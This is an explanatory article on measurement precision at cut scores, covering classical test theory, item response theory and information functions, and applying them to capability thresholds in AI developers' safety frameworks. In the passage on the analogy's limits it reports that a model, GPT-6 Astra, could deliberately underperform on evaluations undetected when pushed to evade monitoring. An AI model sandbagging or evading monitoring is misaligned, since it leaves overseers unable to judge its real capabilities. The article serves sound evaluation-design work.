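# Measurement precision at the cut score, in educational tests and in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

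## What are a cut score, an item and an error of measurement?

A cut score is the point on a test's scale at which a decision changes, most often from fail to pass. Schools and licensing boards have long used cut scores, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now use something similar to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A test that measures well on average can still measure badly near the cut score, where errors are most likely to lead to a wrong decision. The theory of this problem comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement.

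A licensing exam has 100 questions and a cut score of 70. Each question is an item, the general word for one scored question or task. One candidate scores 71 and gets a licence, while another scores 69 and does not. Their scores differ by only two questions, so a lucky guess or a different selection of questions from the same syllabus could have reversed the result. A third candidate scores 85. Luck affected that score too, perhaps by just as much, but only an extraordinary run of bad luck would have turned the pass into a fail.

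### True score, standard error and reliability

The observed score is the number on a candidate's certificate. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines the true score as the average of the observed scores that the same person would get over many repetitions of the test. Because the true score is only an average, even a badly conceived exam has true scores. The error of measurement on a given day is the difference between the observed score and the true score, and the standard error of measurement is the typical size of that difference, in the same units as the score.

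Suppose the exam has a standard error of three points and the errors follow a bell curve. A candidate whose true score is 71 then fails about 37 times in 100 sittings, and a candidate whose true score is 69 passes about as often. Someone with a true score of 85 fails less than once in a million sittings. If the standard error doubles to six points, that person still passes more than 99 times in 100, while the candidate at 71 fails about 43 times in 100.

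A person might repeat a test by answering the same questions next week, new questions on the same syllabus, or the same essay question with a different marker. Each kind of repetition lets in a different source of error. Lee and Harris hold that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose, and that the choice depends on how people will use the scores. They also separate random error from influences that push a score the same way every time. If a mathematics exam's questions are so wordy that they partly test reading, weak readers lose marks at every sitting. The standard error does not include this effect, because their scores are consistently too low.

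Reliability is the broader idea. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes it as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of the test and markers. Testing programmes usually report it as a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If scores on the licensing exam have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. The standard error of three points contributes 9 of that, so the reliability is 0.91.

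Reliability depends heavily on who sat the exam. Suppose the graduates of one selective school answer the same questions, and their scores have a standard deviation of only five points. The total variance is now 25, error still contributes 9, and reliability drops to 0.64. The exam has not changed, and a candidate near 70 is just as likely as before to get a wrong result.

A single figure also averages precision over the whole scale. An exam that measures half the candidates with a standard error of one point and the other half with an error of about four has an overall standard error of three points. The error near the cut could be either one or four, and neither the coefficient nor the overall standard error shows which. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes a 50-item test built from sharp items of medium difficulty. Its standard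 error was about 0.12 for test-takers of average ability and more than 0.50 for those 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The test would be excellent for a cut at the average but poor for a cut at 1.8. Psychometricians call the error at a particular point on the scale the conditional standard error of measurement.

Lee and Harris distinguish two more direct measures for pass-or-fail decisions. Classification consistency is how often a second sitting would give the same verdict, and classification accuracy is how often the verdict matches the one the true score would give. The candidate with a true score of 71 would get the same verdict from two sittings only about 53 times in 100. That figure depends on the error near the cut score of 70 and on how far the true score is from 70, not on how well the exam ranks the other candidates.

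### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

To find where a test is precise, we need to place its items and test-takers on the same scale. Classical test theory, the older body of methods, does not do this. It measures an item's difficulty, as Weiss explains, by the proportion of people who answer it correctly, so the same item looks easy in a strong class and hard in a weak one.

Item response theory (IRT) solves the problem with a model of what happens when one test-taker meets one item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the family of models and trace the version that matters most here, the two-parameter logistic model, to work that Birnbaum published in 1968. It has three ingredients. Ability, written θ, is the test-taker's position on the unobserved scale that the test is meant to measure. Difficulty, written b, is the ability at which a test-taker has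 a 50% chance of passing the item. Discrimination, written a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises as ability passes through that point. The chance of passing is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. For a test-taker whose ability is also 1, the exponent is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so the chance of passing is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For a test-taker at ability 2, the exponent is −1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. At ability 0, the same steps give 27%. The unit of this scale is the logit, so a test-taker one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time when discrimination is 1. The table compares this item with one that has the same difficulty but higher discrimination.

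| Ability (θ) | Chance of passing, a = 1, b = 1 | Chance of passing, a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |

If the cut is at an ability of 1, both items have a difficulty equal to the cut, but a pass on the sharper item is much better evidence that the test-taker is above it. An item gives little information about test-takers whose ability is far from its difficulty. For example, test-takers at abilities 4 and 5 pass the first item 95% and 98% of the time, so their answers hardly help to tell them apart.

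A cut score in marks can be converted to a cut score in ability. On the 100-question exam, a cut score of 70 marks corresponds to the ability at which the chances of passing each item add up to 70. This sum is the true score, calculated here from the items.

A real test may violate the model's assumptions. The basic version assumes that a single ability accounts for performance on every item and that, once ability is fixed, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Ten tasks that depend on the same software violate the second assumption, because a test-taker who cannot operate the software fails all ten. Those failures provide much less evidence than ten independent failures would. Chen and colleagues also describe a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing. It suits multiple-choice questions, where even a test-taker of very low ability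 gets some right.

### Capability thresholds as cut scores

Several AI developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic (2026), in a post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the policy's original principle as an "if-then" commitment to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

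A level of this kind is a capability threshold, and it works much like a cut score. The model is the candidate, and the exam is a capability suite, a set of tasks for judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. The score on the suite is evidence about which side of the threshold the model is on. A developer that wrongly places a model below the threshold releases it with weak protections, while the opposite mistake causes unnecessary expense and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation that it monitors.

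The "then" is firmer in some commitments than in others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. In both cases somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the measurement problem is the same.

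OpenAI made such a decision about a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at that level, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

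Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a candidate's ability exceeds the difficulty of the items, but not by how much. OpenAI was worried instead that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a fresh set of 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into complete attacks. The test suites were therefore only part of the evidence for the verdict. For three and a half weeks, the company acted on "cannot rule out", which amounts to setting a provisional cut score below the real one so that measurement error leads to too much caution rather than too little.

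The analogy has two limits. The first is that an exam board tests a population, while an AI developer tests a single model. A reliability coefficient compares error with the spread of ability among test-takers, and there is no spread with only one. A developer could compute a coefficient over a collection of older and newer models, but adding a few very weak ones would raise it without making the suite measure the model in question more precisely. The standard error at that model's own ability is still meaningful, so it is the more useful figure.

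The classical definition of a true score assumes a person who takes the same test many times and remembers nothing in between, which no human can do. A model is easier to test in this respect, because a developer can come close to these conditions by running it on the same tasks many times from the same starting state. The reruns average out the luck of individual attempts, but they don't show how the model would have done on different tasks. They also don't remove consistent distortions, such as a model underperforming on purpose in every run. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

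The other limit is that the threshold usually describes harm in the world rather than a number of marks. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pictures the threshold as a gate that a particular actor reaches by ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. The same model can therefore be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the threshold but leave a novice far below it.

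CSIS cites two results that show how poorly a score can indicate harm. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial of practical laboratory work with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage process. A test suite built on written protocols could measure protocol-writing very precisely without showing whether a model had crossed a threshold defined by weapons.

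Somebody therefore has to decide which level of ability on the suite corresponds to the harm in the policy, and that judgement is itself uncertain. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. In its post on the third version, the company describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly. Those results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they do not show that it is high either. Part of this ambiguity is ordinary imprecision, since the suite has few or no items near the level of a model that passes nearly all of them, and harder tasks would help. The rest is uncertainty about how the tasks relate to the harm, which rearranging the tasks will not resolve.

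Precision at the cut score is thus only one part of a sound judgement about a threshold, but it is one that the designers of a test suite can control. Many suites spread their tasks from the trivial to the very hard. Do they measure precisely enough at the capability threshold, and would it be better to concentrate the tasks there?

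## How does measurement error change along the scale?

The error at a cut score may be larger or smaller than a test's overall standard error. Classical test theory gives this error in marks, and item response theory gives it in ability. The two seem to contradict each other, because the error in marks is largest in the middle of the scale, where the error in ability is smallest.

### Error in marks

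Nelson (2007), in *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores*, traces the simplest classical formula to Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, who proposed it in 1955. Lord imagined a pool of every question an examiner might ask. A candidate can answer some proportion π of the pool, and the exam is a random sample of n questions from it. The candidate passes each question with probability π, independently of the others, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Its mean is nπ, which is the candidate's true score. Each question adds π(1 − π) to the variance, so the score's variance is nπ(1 − π).

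Nobody knows π, but the observed score x gives an estimate of it, x/n. Putting that estimate into the variance gives x(n − x)/n. This is slightly too small on average, because over many repetitions x(n − x) averages n(n − 1)π(1 − π) and not n²π(1 − π). Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and the square root is the conditional standard error of measurement:

CSEM(x) = √(x(n − x)/(n − 1))

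On a 100-question exam, a score of 50 has an error of √(50 × 50/99), or 5.0 marks. At 70 the error is √(70 × 30/99), or 4.6 marks, and at 95 it is √(95 × 5/99), or 2.2 marks. The error is smaller at 95 because a candidate who knows 95% of the question pool will usually miss only a few questions, so their score varies less between sittings than that of a candidate who knows half the pool and has an even chance on each question.

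This pattern is a problem for pass-or-fail exams because the error is larger near the passing score than where most candidates score. Livingston (1981), in *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests*, observes that scores on such exams tend to cluster between 80% and 90%, while the passing score lies between 60% and 70%. With 100 questions, Lord's formula gives errors of 3.0 to 4.0 marks where the candidates cluster and 4.6 to 4.9 marks around the passing score. The published average error therefore mostly reflects candidates well above the passing score. Suppose that average is three marks and the passing score is 70. On a bell-curve approximation, a candidate with a true score of 75 would score below 70 about 5 times in 100. With the formula's error of 4.3 marks at 75, that would happen about 12 times in 100.

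Lord's formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that a test's questions are a random sample. Exam boards usually follow a blueprint that fixes how many questions come from each topic, and they often balance difficulty as well. Psychometricians call the result a stratified test. Random sampling might produce 60 easy questions in one edition and 40 in the next, and Lord's formula includes this variation in the error. A test stratified by difficulty has the same number of easy questions in every edition, so the formula overstates its error.

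Livingston derived a formula for tests of this kind. The correction is easiest to see by treating each group of questions as a short test, applying the binomial formula to it, and adding the squared errors. Suppose an exam always has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a candidate scores 70 by answering 45 easy and 25 hard questions correctly. The squared error is 45 × 5/49, or 4.6, for the easy group and 25 × 25/49, or 12.8, for the hard group. The square root of the total is 4.2 marks, compared with 4.6 from the uncorrected formula. If the candidate had done equally well on both groups, the correction would have made almost no difference.

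Other corrections also reduce the estimated error. In *Standard Errors of Measurement at Different Ability Levels*, Lord (1984) outlined four methods for estimating the standard error at a cut score from a single administration of a test. One of them, Method IV, multiplies the binomial error by a constant to make it consistent with the test's overall reliability. Nelson applied Method IV and the uncorrected binomial formula to a 70-item test that 609 people had taken. The conventional standard error, which the testers would normally have published, was 3.32 marks. At a cut score of 49, or 70% of the marks, both estimates were larger: Method IV gave 3.47 and the uncorrected formula gave 3.86. Moving the cut down to 35, the middle of the scale, raised them to 3.79 and 4.21.

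A method that Thorndike proposed in 1951 can check the formulas against data without assuming a binomial distribution. It splits each person's test into two matching halves and measures how far the half-scores disagree. The average disagreement among people with the same total score estimates the error at that score. Nelson describes a study in which Feldt applied this method to more than 15,000 test-takers. The results were close to those from a stratified binomial model at every score level, while the uncorrected binomial errors were considerably higher except at the extremes. With a sample of 359, however, the estimates from Thorndike's method varied erratically between score bands, because some bands had fewer than 20 people.

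Lek and Van De Schoot (2018), in *A Comparison of the Single, Conditional and Person-Specific Standard Error of Measurement*, treat the choice of standard error as a general trade-off between bias and variance. A single standard error for everyone is stable but may be wrong for a particular person, whereas one for a small group fits its members better but is estimated from less data.

In *A Comparison of Five Methods for Estimating the Standard Error of Measurement at Specific Score Levels*, Feldt, Steffen and Gupta (1985) found the same overall pattern with all five methods. Error was largest near the middle of the score scale and fell sharply towards the extremes. They expected the same pattern in most standardized tests of achievement and ability, though perhaps not in tests built on other principles.

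At the top of the scale, Lord's formula gives a score of 100 out of 100 an estimated error of √(100 × 0/99), which is zero. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would then count as an error-free measurement. Zero is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would change on similar items, but it is useless for judging how precisely the model's ability is known.

### Error in ability

Item response theory measures precision with a quantity called information, which R. A. Fisher defined as the reciprocal of the variance of a parameter's estimates (Baker and Kim, 2017, *The Information Function*). If estimates of a test-taker's ability have a variance of 0.04, the information is 1/0.04, or 25.

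To find the information in one item, imagine that a test-taker answers m identical copies of it, each with a chance P of success. The share of copies passed has a variance of P(1 − P)/m. Let P′ be the slope of the item's curve, meaning how fast the chance of passing rises per logit of ability. Dividing an error in the share by P′ turns it into an error in ability, so the variance in ability is P(1 − P)/(mP′²). The information is the reciprocal of this, mP′²/(P(1 − P)), and each copy contributes

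I = P′²/(P(1 − P))

Samejima, in *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing*, attributes this definition of item information to Birnbaum's work of 1968. An item is informative if its curve is steep compared with the randomness of the answer. In the two-parameter logistic model the slope is aP(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination. Squaring the slope and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves

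I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the test-taker's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. The information therefore peaks at a²/4 and falls as θ moves away from b in either direction, because success or failure becomes more predictable.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.25 | 1.00 |
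| 1 logit | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 logits | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 logits | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Doubling an item's discrimination makes it four times as informative about a test-taker whose ability exactly matches its difficulty. But the more discriminating item gives less information than the other about test-takers more than about 1.7 logits from that difficulty, because its response curve has already flattened out there.

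The information in a whole test is the total over its items, as Newsom (2025) notes in teaching material on categorical data. Plotted against ability, the total is the test information function. The standard error follows directly:

standard error of ability = 1/√(test information)

A test of 100 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability, has a total information of 25 and a standard error of 0.20 logits. Halving that error requires four times as many items, or the same number with twice the discrimination. Adding up information across items is valid only if answers are independent once ability is fixed.

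Samejima applies the formula to selection decisions. If errors follow a bell curve, a test-taker two standard errors from the cut is classified correctly 97.7% of the time. To reach that accuracy for someone half a logit from the cut, the test needs a standard error of 0.25 logits, which corresponds to information of 16. That takes at least 64 items with a discrimination of 1. For someone a quarter of a logit from the cut, it takes at least 256. In theory, no finite number of items is enough for someone exactly at the cut, so a test designer has to choose the smallest distance from the cut at which the test should be this accurate.

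Capability suites can be much smaller than this. OpenAI's fresh set for testing Astra had 20 vulnerabilities. Twenty tasks with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty exactly equal to the model's ability would give an information of 5 and a standard error of about 0.45 logits. The model would have to be about 0.9 logits from the threshold for the same 97.7% confidence. That margin would be narrower if the tasks had higher discrimination and wider if their difficulty were far from the model's ability.

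The square-root formula is also an approximation that improves as a test gets longer. It applies to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Samejima simulated 100 such estimates at each of several ability levels, with test information between about 7 and 22, and judged that the errors followed the predicted bell curve fairly well. *Estimation of Conditional Standard Errors of Measurement for MLE Scores in MST* (2026) compared formula-based errors with simulated ones for multistage tests, which route test-takers to easier or harder blocks of items as they go, and found that the two converged as the tests became longer. A simulation is therefore a sensible check on the formula for a suite of 20 tasks. The formula also assumes that the estimated item properties are exact.

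Birnbaum also showed that test information is the most that any scoring method can extract from the answers, as Samejima explains. Counting correct answers reaches this limit only if all items have the same discrimination. For example, a test with 50 items of discrimination 0.5 and 50 of discrimination 1.5, all at the test-taker's level, has an information of 31.25. The count yields only 25, because it gives every correct answer the same credit, however well the item discriminates. Weighting each correct answer by the item's discrimination recovers the difference and lowers the standard error from 0.20 to 0.18 logits.

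In *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, van der Linden credits Birnbaum with introducing the three-parameter model but traces the two-parameter model to Lord's 1952 work, which used a curve of a slightly different mathematical form.

### What guessing costs

In the three-parameter model, c stands for the minimum chance of success. The chance of passing becomes

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

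With four answer options and blind guessing, c is 0.25. The curve then starts at 25% and not at zero, and a test-taker at the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, gives the information as

I = a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

When c is zero, this reduces to a²P(1 − P). When c is 0.25 and a is 1, the information at the item's difficulty is (0.375/0.625) × 0.5², or 0.15. Without guessing it would be 0.25, so guessing reduces the information by 40%.

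The peak also moves. Setting the derivative of the information to zero puts the maximum at

θ = b + (1/a) × ln((1 + √(1 + 8c))/2)

A multiple-choice item with guessing parameter c = 0.25 and discrimination a = 1 gives the most information 0.31 logits above its difficulty b. Its information there is 0.155, which is 38% below the peak for an item with the same discrimination and no guessing. At their peaks, 100 such multiple-choice items give about as much information as 62 items without guessing.

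Guessing removes about 74% of an item's information for a test-taker two logits below its difficulty, but only about 27% for one two logits above. This is because a weak test-taker's successes are mostly luck and give little information about ability, while a strong test-taker's failures are as informative as they would be without guessing. An item that can be guessed therefore measures best somewhat above its nominal difficulty, so a designer who wants precision at a given cut should choose items slightly easier than the cut.

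Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, found that when test-takers can guess correctly, precision is highest at an ability level appreciably above the one where the pass rate is halfway between chance and 100%. If the chance of guessing correctly is one in four, the halfway point is a 62.5% pass rate, while precision in the three-parameter model peaks at a pass rate of 68%.

In capability suites, guessing reduces precision mainly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. A model that has to produce a working exploit is very unlikely to succeed by guessing.

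### Why the two errors move in opposite directions

Measurement error is largest in the middle of the scale under classical theory and smallest there under item response theory. Lertap's *Conditional SEMs (csem1 report)*, a help page for item-analysis software, notes this reversal and correctly rejects the common complaint that classical theory cannot describe how error varies. The pattern reverses because the two theories express error in different units, and the conversion between those units changes along the scale.

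In an example from Lord's 1952 monograph, test-takers of extremely low ability average 0.3 marks, with a standard error of only 0.2, and a considerably more able group averages 0.31. The error in marks is small, but the test can hardly tell the two groups apart. Lord concluded that the standard error of the test score is necessarily smallest for the people among whom the test discriminates least. A useful measure of precision must therefore account for how many marks a given gain in ability is worth. Lord divided the slope of the expected score against ability by the standard error in marks, and noted that for identical items the reciprocal of this index is the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability.

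The table works this through for 100 items with a discrimination of 1, no guessing and the same difficulty.

| Expected marks | Ability above the items' difficulty (logits) | Error in marks | Marks gained per logit | Error in ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 4.6 | 21 | 0.22 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The error in ability equals the error in marks divided by the marks gained per logit. As the expected mark rises from 50 to 99, the error in marks falls to a fifth of its size, but each logit of ability adds only a twenty-fifth as many marks, so the error in ability grows fivefold. Raising the expected mark from 50 to 54 takes 0.16 logits of extra ability, while raising it from 95 to 99 takes 1.65.

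When every item has a discrimination of 1, the error in marks and the error in ability are exact reciprocals, whatever the mix of difficulties. The variance of the marks is V, the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. The slope of each item's curve is also P(1 − P), so the marks gained per logit also equal V. The error in marks is therefore √V, and the error in ability is √V/V, or 1/√V. If all items share some other discrimination a, the product of the two errors is 1/a. When discriminations differ or guessing affects the marks, the relation is no longer exact, but the errors still move in opposite directions near the top of the scale, where each further gain in ability adds fewer marks.

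The chance of a wrong decision is the same in marks or logits, as long as the error and the distance from the cut are in the same unit. Suppose a test-taker's ability is 0.2 logits above the cut on the test in the table. If the cut is at 70 marks, 0.2 logits is about 0.9 standard errors, and the test-taker fails about 18% of the time. If the cut is at 95 marks, it is only about 0.4 standard errors, and the failure rate is about 33%. The error in marks is less than half as large at 95 as at 70, so judging by that error alone would wrongly suggest that the cut at 95 is safer.

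A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so for a capability suite it is more natural to report the error in ability than the error in the score. A developer who attaches a binomial margin of error to a score of 95% will publish a reassuringly narrow interval, even though the suite has begun to measure ability less precisely at that level.

### What professional standards ask for

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under Standard 2.14 of the 2014 edition, testers should report conditional standard errors at several score levels, where possible and appropriate, unless there is evidence that the error is constant. If a test has cut scores for selection or classification, they should report the standard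 errors "in the vicinity of each cut score". According to the accompanying comment, an ordinary reliability study usually has a large enough sample for this, and testers should specify the model they used to calculate the errors.

Under Standard 2.13, testers should give the error in the units of each score they report. The units matter because the pattern of error reverses between marks and ability, and the 2014 edition warns that restating errors on another scale can produce quite different trends in precision. It also cautions that an information function is based on results from a particular occasion or setting. The function does not show how much scores would vary across other occasions or settings.

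Standard 2.16 concerns the decision itself and requires an estimate of classification consistency, as a percentage of test-takers. This is a separate requirement because converting a standard error into that percentage requires strong assumptions about how true scores and errors are distributed.

The consistency percentage can mislead on its own. Nelson gives the example of a physics exam that an engineering school in Latin America used to screen 11,190 applicants. The exam had 25 items and a passing score of 13, and only 3% passed. Its estimated consistency was 96%, but when nearly everybody fails, two sittings will give nearly everybody the same result even if they measure very little. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa for this exam was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the statistical model.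 Most of the 96% came from applicants far below the cut, and the standard error near the cut would have been more informative about the close cases.

According to Nelson, the requirements on cut scores first appeared in the 1999 edition of the *Standards* and were still not widely used eight years later. Accreditation gives testers one practical reason to comply. According to the Lertap help page, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, a US body, allows programmes to report the standard error at the cut score. The *Standards* may also change. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) lists artificial intelligence and automation among the topics that members of the National Council on Measurement in Education want a new edition to address.

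The 2014 edition defines a test as a set of tasks that elicit a sample of an examinee's behaviour in some domain. A capability suite fits that definition well enough for its designers to adopt the requirement. The edition also calls for greater precision when a decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, and more modest precision when other evidence can corroborate the result. A developer deciding whether to release a model may face both conditions, since the decision is serious but expert testing can be compared with the score.

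### Precision at the cut in 32 medical exams

Lahner, Schauber and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams*, calculated precision at the cut for real exams under both theories. They analysed 32 end-of-term exams held in 2016 at three Swiss medical schools, covering the first to the fifth year of study. Each exam had 59 to 150 items (103 on average) and 146 to 378 candidates. Most items asked for the single best of five answers, and about 31% asked candidates to mark four statements as true or false. Panels had set the cut scores by judging the content. The cut scores ranged from 47.5% to 70% of the marks and averaged 56.6%.

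Errors in marks and in logits are not directly comparable, so the researchers converted both into a conditional reliability:

conditional reliability = 1 − CSEM²/(variance of scores)

A value of 0.75 means that the error at that point is half the standard deviation of the scores, and a value of 0.88 means that it is about a third. The classical version used Lord's binomial formula. The other version took the error from the test information of a fitted one-parameter model, in which all items have the same discrimination.

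The two theories gave matching results on the usual overall measures, with an average reliability across the exams of 0.85 under both. Their results differed along the scale, as the reciprocal relation predicts. Classical reliability was lowest, at 0.74, for candidates with 50% to 60% of the marks and rose to 0.96 for those with 95%. Under item response theory, reliability peaked at 0.89 for candidates with about half the marks and fell to 0.58 for those with 95%.

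| Conditional reliability at the cut score | Classical theory | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 32 exams | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Range | 0.52 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Share of exams above 0.8 | 30% | 97% |

Most of the exams fell short of 0.8 at the cut under the classical calculation, while nearly all exceeded it under item response theory, even though the candidates and their answers were the same. Lahner and colleagues say that it would be dubious to choose a theory because it gives the higher number. They prefer item response theory chiefly because it places items and candidates on one scale, which suits an exam meant to establish a minimum level of competence.

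The classical figure in particular is open to doubt. The schools built their exams to blueprints, and the items ranged from ones hardly anybody could answer to ones everybody could. Nelson's comparisons show that the uncorrected binomial formula overstates the error in those conditions, so some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.88 comes from using a crude version of the classical method. A stratified formula would probably have narrowed the gap.

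The higher figure may also overstate precision somewhat. The one-parameter model ignores guessing, although a candidate who guesses blindly among five answers has a one in five chance of being right. By the more sensitive of two checks, the model also fit about 13% of an exam's items poorly on average, and 40% in one exam. Most of these were easy items with low discrimination. The model assumes that all items discriminate equally, so it overstates how much information these items give.

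Like the ordinary coefficient, conditional reliability depends on who sat the exam, because the formula divides by the variance of the group. The classical figure at the cut fell from an average of 0.81 in first-year exams to 0.56 in fifth-year exams, and the other figure fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Both fell because weaker students had dropped out and those who remained were more alike. This outweighed the precision that later exams should have gained from tending to have more items. Classical reliability at the cut was 0.96 for the exam with the widest range of scores and 0.56 for the one with the narrowest.

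The exams did well under item response theory partly because their cuts, which averaged 56.6%, were close to the point where the information peaked. If the schools had set their cuts at 95%, the same items would have given a reliability of about 0.58. Lahner and colleagues therefore caution that the results might differ for other cut scores. They also suggest that exam designers could mainly select items that are informative at the cut, which would raise precision there and might allow a shorter exam.

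## How much is gained by placing the most discriminating items at the cut?

Suppose a forty-item test has a single cut, and the designer knows where it lies on the ability scale. Each item has a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. If every item's difficulty equals the cut, each provides 0.25 units of information there, so the total is 10 and the standard error is 0.32 logits.

The same forty items could instead be spread evenly from −4 to +4 logits, one every 0.2 logits. This range is wide enough that a test-taker at its centre passes the easiest items about 98% of the time and the hardest about 2%. With the cut at the centre, the information there is 4.8, less than half what the peaked test gives. With the cut at the top end, the information roughly halves again, to 2.5, because no items lie above the cut. With the cut two logits beyond the top of the range, it is 0.6.

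The table gives these results, and repeats them for items with a discrimination of 2.

| Forty items | Information at the cut, a = 1 | Standard error (logits) | Information at the cut, a = 2 | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the cut | 10 | 0.32 | 40 | 0.16 |
| Spread over 8 logits, cut in the middle | 4.8 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Spread over 8 logits, cut at the top end | 2.5 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
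| Spread over 8 logits, cut 2 logits beyond the top | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

When the items have a discrimination of 1, a test-taker needs to be 0.63 logits from the cut to have a 97.7% chance of being classified correctly on the peaked test. On the spread test, the distance is 0.91 logits if the cut is in the middle of the test's range, 1.3 if it is at the top end, and 2.6 if it is beyond the top end.

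In the last row, the more discriminating items measure less precisely at the cut than the less discriminating ones, because their response curves flatten out before they reach it. Using more discriminating items therefore doesn't fix a test that is too easy for its cut.

### Where the difference comes from

In the two-parameter model, the information curve of an item with discrimination a peaks at a²/4 and has an area of a. The information at any point is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing the item, and this equals a times the slope of the item's response curve. Over the whole scale the slope adds up to 1, because P rises from 0 to 1, so the information adds up to a. Doubling the discrimination therefore makes the information curve four times as high but only doubles its area.

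A peaked test benefits from the height. With n items its information at the cut is na²/4. On a spread test, most items are too easy or too hard for a test-taker at the cut, and only a few are close. Their average contribution is the area of one curve divided by the width W of the spread, so the total is about na/W. Dividing the first total by the second gives

peaked information / spread information ≈ aW/4

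For a spread of eight logits, the formula gives a ratio of 2 when a = 1 and 4 when a = 2, which matches the table. The advantage of a peaked test over a spread one grows as the items become more discriminating, because doubling their discrimination quadruples the information of a peaked test but only doubles that of a spread one.

An exact version goes back to Birnbaum. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*, a research memorandum from the University of Chicago, write the standard error as √(C/n) and call C the error coefficient. They use the Rasch model, in which every item has a discrimination of 1. If all the items match the test-taker's ability, C is 4. If the items are evenly spread, C is W/(P₁ − P₂), where P₁ is the chance of passing the easiest item and P₂ the chance of passing the hardest. Other discriminations only change the unit in which the width counts,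 from W to aW, so the exact ratio is

aW / (4(P₁ − P₂))

When the cut is near the middle of a wide spread, P₁ − P₂ is almost 1 and the ratio is aW/4. At either end of the spread, the difference is about one half, which doubles the ratio to aW/2. As the cut moves beyond either end, the difference shrinks towards zero and the ratio grows without limit.

Information is proportional to the number of items, so the ratio converts into test length. The next table gives the number of evenly spread items needed to match the precision of forty items placed at the cut, when the cut is in the middle of the spread.

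| Width of the spread (logits) | Items needed, a = 1 | Items needed, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 43 | 53 |
| 4 | 53 | 83 |
| 8 | 83 | 160 |
| 12 | 121 | 240 |

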